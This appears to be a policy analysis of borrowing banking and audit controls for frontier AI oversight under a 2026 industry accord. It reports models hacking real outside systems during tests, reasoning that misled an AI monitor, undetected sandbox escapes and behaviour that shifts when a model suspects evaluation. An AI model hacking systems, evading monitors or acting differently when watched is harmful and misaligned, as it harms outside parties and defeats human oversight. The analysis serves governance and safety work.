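Banks have had mixed experience with the three lines model. In 2013, after the financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that the model had given them a "wholly misplaced sense of security".

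The accord fits the three-lines model only roughly. Its internal controls correspond to the first line. But it has a single internal team where a bank has separate second and third lines, and it does not require this team to be independent of the people who run the controls. In September the team's task was to make sure the controls worked. The December list describes the task as monitoring model safety, which is closer to the work of a bank's risk department. A company could therefore meet the deadline with a team that monitors its models, even if nobody inside the company checks that team.

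The EU's code of practice is closer to the banking version. It asks developers to assign separate responsibility for managing risks, for supporting and monitoring that work, and for assuring the board or a similar body that the work is adequate.

### Listed-company audit

The accord bears a stronger resemblance to the audit of a listed company's accounts.

| Layer of the accord | Nearest equivalent in a listed company | What the accord leaves out |
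|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Controls over financial reporting | A recognised framework, such as COSO, for judging them |
| Internal team | Internal audit department | Independence from managers |
| External auditor or evaluator | Audit firm that gives an opinion on the controls | Registration and inspection by a public body, and a published opinion |
| Independent board committee | Audit committee | The power to hire and dismiss the auditor |

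The accord's call for "internal controls" that are "operating as intended" also sounds like an auditor's wording. Most of the signatories probably knew this system well. Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Nvidia have to follow it as listed companies, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Meta had an even closer precedent in its 2019 settlement of an FTC privacy case. Besides paying $5 billion, it had to run a privacy programme with compliance officers, have an independent assessor review the programme, and set up an independent privacy committee of its board. Those are nearly the same four layers, and Zuckerberg had worked under them for years before he drafted the accord. If he did adapt them, Meta would have turned a regulator's requirement into a voluntary commitment for its whole industry.

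This is only an inference, because press accounts of the drafting identify the people involved but not the templates they worked from. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg told journalists to expect internal risk review and external auditors, which would fit banking, financial audit or the FTC settlement equally well. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House task force that published the deadlines, once headed the SEC, which regulates listed companies. He may have had those companies in mind when the task force set the dates, but that is not evidence of what the September text was based on. At least one part of the accord, the promise to keep AI models from hacking other systems, owes little to older templates. It has no counterpart in accounting, and Mascellino connects it to the recent incidents at Anthropic,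 Meta and OpenAI.

### Who may audit a frontier developer?

In listed companies, much of the auditor's value comes from rules about who may do the job, but the accord has no such rules. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that it does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore both keep the promise to have an external auditor assess whether their controls work, but with assessments of very different rigour. One might hire specialists to spend three months trying to make its model escape from a test environment, while the other might hire an accountant to confirm that its safety team met every month and kept minutes.

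Like Langenbucher, Desai worries that customers will read too much into a narrow assessment. She wants assessors to meet minimum qualifications and to state in their reports what they excluded. Patrick Sullivan of A-LIGN, another audit firm, makes a similar case in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), arguing that a credible market would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones.

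Both firms sell audits and would gain from rules that kept cheaper competitors out. Accreditation, which Desai recommends where appropriate, would favour firms like Schellman that already have it. It could exclude small research groups that know more about how models fail but have never applied for it. Desai concedes part of this, writing that technical evaluators and assurance professionals each have skills the other lacks and that neither is automatically able to assess every aspect of a system.

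The gap they describe is real, whatever their motives. *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026), from the trade magazine Human Resources Director, which doesn't sell audits, also notes that the pact names no auditors. Unless the companies or the task force agree on auditor qualifications before 31 December, each developer will choose its first auditor by its own criteria.

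## Does the borrowing help or distort frontier AI governance?

The six signatories of the White House accord must hire auditors by 31 December, and those auditors will probably use methods from accounting, banking and computer security. Supporters think borrowing these methods is the quickest way to put useful checks on frontier developers, while critics think it aims those checks at the wrong risks. Incidents in 2026, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests, offer some evidence for both views. Borrowed controls could probably have caught the faulty setup that made the incidents possible, but they were much less likely to reveal how the models would behave once the setup failed.

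### The case for borrowing

Jonas Schuett, who proposed internal audit for frontier developers, has also looked for methods outside banking. In *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), Leonie Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries and suggested how AI companies could apply them to catastrophic risks. They conceded that the techniques would be obvious to risk managers elsewhere and would not be enough for AI, but argued that companies should not skip such a straightforward step.

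One of the ten is bow tie analysis. An analyst draws a dangerous event in the middle of a page, with its possible causes on the left and consequences on the right, then marks the barriers on each path. If the event is "a model under test reaches the internet", the barriers on the left include a blocked connection and a check that the block works. Those on the right include a monitor that stops the test. A path with only one barrier is an obvious place to add another. A developer could draw this diagram in an afternoon without a theory of AI.

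Supporters see other practical advantages. People who have validated bank models know how to ask for evidence and resist a manager who wants quick approval, so they would have to learn about AI but would already understand independent review. A director who has sat on an audit committee already knows what it means for a control to fail. Courts will hear AI cases before legislatures settle what developers owe the public, and Hurwitz and Lu expect standards to help expert witnesses explain which precautions were feasible.

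The more careful borrowers adapt the practices they borrow. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Siméon Campos, Henry Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) starts from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It asks developers to decide how much risk is tolerable, then translate that into pairs of measurable thresholds. For example, if a model's score on a hacking test passes one threshold, its containment must meet the other. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI* (2025), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, adapts NIST's AI RMF. It asks developers to set limits for unacceptable risk and to decide at major stages of development whether to continue, both of which NIST had left open.

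The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began similar work in October 2026. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) describes AISI's plan to help developers establish practices that could later inform formal standards. AISI does not seek to mandate any itself.

### What four borrowed controls would have caught

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents in which models broke into outside organisations' systems. It disclosed a fourth in September. All four happened in hacking exercises that the same outside partner had built. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software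 that 15 outside systems installed.

**An inventory** would have helped mainly with the search afterwards. A bank's inventory covers models under development as well as those in use, so a developer's equivalent would have listed the unreleased research model involved in one incident. But the fault was in the test environments, and Anthropic might have found the incidents sooner if it had kept a reliable list of those environments and their connections. Its first search missed a group of runs with internet access, and it found the fourth incident, from January, only in August. The company then screened about 481 million records and found no other case as severe. An inventory would presumably still have listed these exercises as having no internet access, because that is what people believed.

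Independent validation might have changed which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company trained one version partly on tasks meant to teach it limits, such as impossible tasks where it earned reward only by accepting failure. A second version, trained without those tasks, did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it much more usable. The difference in test results was within the usual variation between training runs, and Anthropic chose the second version. The company is now reasonably confident that removing the tasks was a mistake. A reviewer with the authority to delay a release could have demanded more tests before anyone dismissed the difference as noise.

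The reviewer would still have needed to think of the right test. Anthropic had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs that it was simulated with signs that it was real. When Anthropic built one after the incidents, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs. The automated tester was trying to provoke such behaviour, so the rate may overstate the danger in ordinary use, but a handful of runs would have been enough to reveal the problem.

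Being independent does not give an evaluator that kind of foresight. AISI does not answer to Anthropic, yet it had an incident of its own with Mythos 5. AISI had given agents internet access for a hacking test, and in a small number of runs they acted against real people unconnected to the test. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute paused its riskiest tests, then tightened internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests.

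**Monitoring** could have stopped the incidents, but only if it worked much faster than a bank's. The lender in the earlier example noticed a problem with its loan model in the second month, while each of these test runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Anthropic checked the records of the first three incidents against three kinds of monitor. Only the one that reviews records afterwards was designed to catch unusually reckless actions like these.

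| Monitor | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.7 | Research model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter against hacking requests | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it | Would have blocked it |
| Check on each action before the model takes it | Would have denied 66% of actions | Would have denied 55% | Would have denied 7% |
| Review of records afterwards | Flagged about 1% of actions, so probably a miss | Flagged about half the actions in the attack | Caught it, but only because the model wrote about the harm |

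The hacking filter does best, but testers cannot use it in a hacking exercise because it would block the exercise. Newer monitors that Anthropic designed to stop escapes from test environments reliably catch all this behaviour, though known failures are easier to catch.

The review of records missed Mythos 5 because its written reasoning led the monitor, another AI model, to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic hid the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Bank validators would recognise the problem, since they are supposed to examine a developer's evidence instead of relying on the developer's account of it. But with the reasoning hidden, the monitor would have missed the research model, whose actions alone did not trigger a flag. A developer therefore needs to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning.

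Whether an external audit would have caught the problem depends on what the auditor tested. The first three incidents consisted of six of the 141,006 runs, so an auditor who read 25 runs chosen at random would have had about a one in 940 chance of seeing any of the six. An auditor who tried to open a website from inside one of the faulty exercises would have found the problem in minutes, provided the audit covered the partner's systems. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the exercises had been properly isolated.

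Outside review did help uncover the missing runs. Anthropic found them while assembling records for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, which it had engaged to investigate. Their agreement gives METR access to records from outside the period of the incidents and lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information with it.

METR had much less information when it separately reviewed part of Anthropic's August risk report. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on the company's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted what they wrote, but it redacted nothing, and they kept their conclusions. Reviewers working on those terms can find weak reasoning in a report, but not an open internet connection that the report's writers do not know about. *Anthropic Grants AI Safety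 Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes the closer access that METR's researchers now have and the questions it raises about their independence. The accord requires an external auditor or evaluator but does not specify how much either may see.

### When a model suspects a test

Validation depends on a model behaving the same way in a test as in use. The bank's loan formula does, giving an applicant the same 11.9% risk of default in both settings, but a frontier model may not.

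In December 2026 AISI published evidence that these models are becoming harder to oversee. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of cases, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. That figure alone does not invalidate the test, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or accept it and behave the same way.

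Some evidence suggests that such suspicions change behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. It took the shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the instructions began by saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the previous model, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57% to 53%. If a validator had set a limit of 10%, Fable 5.2 would have passed only when told it was in a benchmark. peralice did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

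A test that looks artificial could also make a model seem more dangerous than it would be in real use. In Anthropic's recreated hacking exercise, every harmful run involved a model that had expressed a belief that something about the situation was fake. This is limited comfort, since Mythos 5 wrongly treated the real internet as a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They advise evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

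A validator therefore needs to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested, and in which direction. Anthropic linked the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made in 43% of audit records for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company offers little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. One way to estimate the effect is to run the same test with and without cues that it is a test, and to report both results.

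Relying less on testing and more on monitoring models in use would have its own problems. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening too, some faster than they expected. AISI asked models to escape from simulated test environments while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest environment, 45% of the attempts Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of all cases, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of the total. The version AISI tested lacked the safeguards of the released model. AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly where a model would need long reasoning to misbehave or would struggle to hide it.

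### Whose losses count, and when

Critics can argue that banking guidance focuses on the wrong kind of harm for frontier AI. The 2026 text, SR 26-2, defines model risk by its adverse financial consequences. The Federal Reserve and OCC suggest portfolio size as one measure of a bank's exposure to a model. A hacking exercise with an unreleased model affects no portfolio and earns no revenue. A developer that copied this approach could have ranked the exercises behind the 2026 incidents as immaterial, even though the incidents harmed outside organisations.

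A borrower can change the definition more easily than the incentive that made it work in banking. SR 11-7, the 2011 text, had a broader definition, and NIST's AI RMF counts harm to people, organisations and ecosystems. But a bank whose loan model fails loses its own money. If a developer worth $500 billion caused a catastrophe that cost $5 trillion, its shareholders could lose at most a tenth of that sum. The record of the chemical companies in Responsible Care, which had fewer accidents but polluted more, largely fits this argument. A better definition therefore needs support from someone outside the company who can penalise the company for harm to strangers.

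Another objection is that the banking approach may check frontier models too late. Banking guidance ties a model's risk closely to its purpose and use, and banks generally validate a model before they first use it. But frontier models can cause harm before anyone outside the company developing them uses them, since a thief could steal one or it could break out of a test. AISI now describes risks as emerging earlier, during development.

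Supporters can answer that a developer may treat training and testing as uses that each need approval. Campos and colleagues recommend doing much of the risk work before the final training run, partly because it is less burdensome then. This adaptation seems sound, but a company has to make it deliberately. The company should also leave out SR 26-2's exception that lets a bank with an urgent business need use a model before validation is complete, under closer limits. Frontier developers race to release models and could call almost any launch urgent.

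### Risks without a record

The bank could measure the loan model's flaw after a year and 10,000 loans. This kind of outcomes analysis does not work for catastrophes. To be 95% confident that a model's annual chance of causing one is below one in 1,000, an analyst would need about 3,000 years of use without a catastrophe, added up across all models. With 30 frontier models in use at a time, that would take a century. Developers replace their models every few months, so most of the record would concern systems that no longer existed.

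Other industries with rare disasters study near misses, but AI developers have the advantage of being able to return a model to a decision point and rerun it. A bank cannot repeat a loan to see whether the borrower defaults again. In one of the 2026 incidents, the research model correctly identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it stopped only about 5.5% of the time, so a log of the original run alone would have been falsely reassuring.

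Studying near misses still helps little with kinds of harm that have produced none. For those, Koessler and Schuett suggest structured judgement, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts make anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise. This shows where the experts disagree, but they have no catastrophes to check their estimates against. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Markus Anderljung argue that it is more principled to limit risk directly, for instance by capping how much a model may raise the likelihood of a costly cyberattack, but they think risk estimates are still too unreliable to decide most cases. They recommend relying mainly on limits on a model's capabilities, which are easier to test, and using risk limits to help set them. This approach still depends on models either not recognising the tests or behaving no differently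 when they do.

### Minimums and withdrawn sources

A borrowed standard could also become the most that anyone does. Suppose one developer gives outside testers 12 weeks with each new model and five others give them two weeks. An industry standard of six weeks might lead all six developers to allow six weeks, which would raise total testing time from 22 weeks to 36. But if the developer that used to allow 12 weeks had the most capable model, the model most in need of testing would get half as much time as before.

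The developer would have some reason to keep its 12 weeks. Hurwitz and Lu found that courts almost never treat compliance with a standard as conclusive, so a company that stops at the minimum can still lose a lawsuit. A law that gave full protection at six weeks would remove that reason. The danger is greater for AI because its standards are arriving before anyone has much experience of accidents, so an early minimum may be too low. A review date would help, as would a rule requiring more testing as models become more capable.

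An agency can also narrow or withdraw the source guidance for its own reasons, as the banking agencies did with SR 11-7. A developer that had copied the older text into its policy could keep using it, but the text would no longer have the examiners' authority behind it.

Standards written for frontier AI have the same problem. Anthropic no longer organises its own policy around safety levels, and a government can change what it asks of AISI or NIST. A specialised body should at least make its changes with AI in mind. A statute that names a fixed edition is safer than any voluntary source for a rule that has to outlast a change of management or government, though the edition will go out of date.

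### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides should be able to agree on much. Few critics would object to a reviewer who does not report to the head of product, and Koessler and Schuett already concede that borrowed techniques are insufficient. The two sides' main factual disagreement is whether small failures give warning of large ones.

Most borrowed methods work only if small failures help predict large ones. The 2026 incidents partly support this assumption, because Anthropic had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier reports on its models. In all four incidents the models pursued the task they had been given, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they did. But Anthropic's tests before release did not reveal how severe the problem was. A model that behaved well whenever it suspected a test, and badly only when the stakes were high, would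 leave few small failures to study.

They also disagree about what borrowing displaces. Suppose the risk of an AI catastrophe is 2% a year, borrowed controls would cut it to 1.8%, and a regime designed for frontier AI would cut it to 1% but take three years to build. The annual risks over ten years add up to 13% without borrowing and 12.4% with it. If the borrowed controls reassured politicians and so delayed the better regime by two years, the total would rise to 14%. With these figures, borrowing does more harm than good if it delays the better regime by more than nine months. If borrowed controls cut the risk to 1.5% instead, that threshold would be three years.

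Supporters tend to expect more benefit from the borrowing than critics do, and little delay to binding rules. They can cite AISI's plan to develop voluntary practices into formal standards, and the accord's signatories acknowledged that its steps might later become law. Critics can answer that US financial audit got binding rules on internal control only after Enron, ten years after COSO published its voluntary framework.
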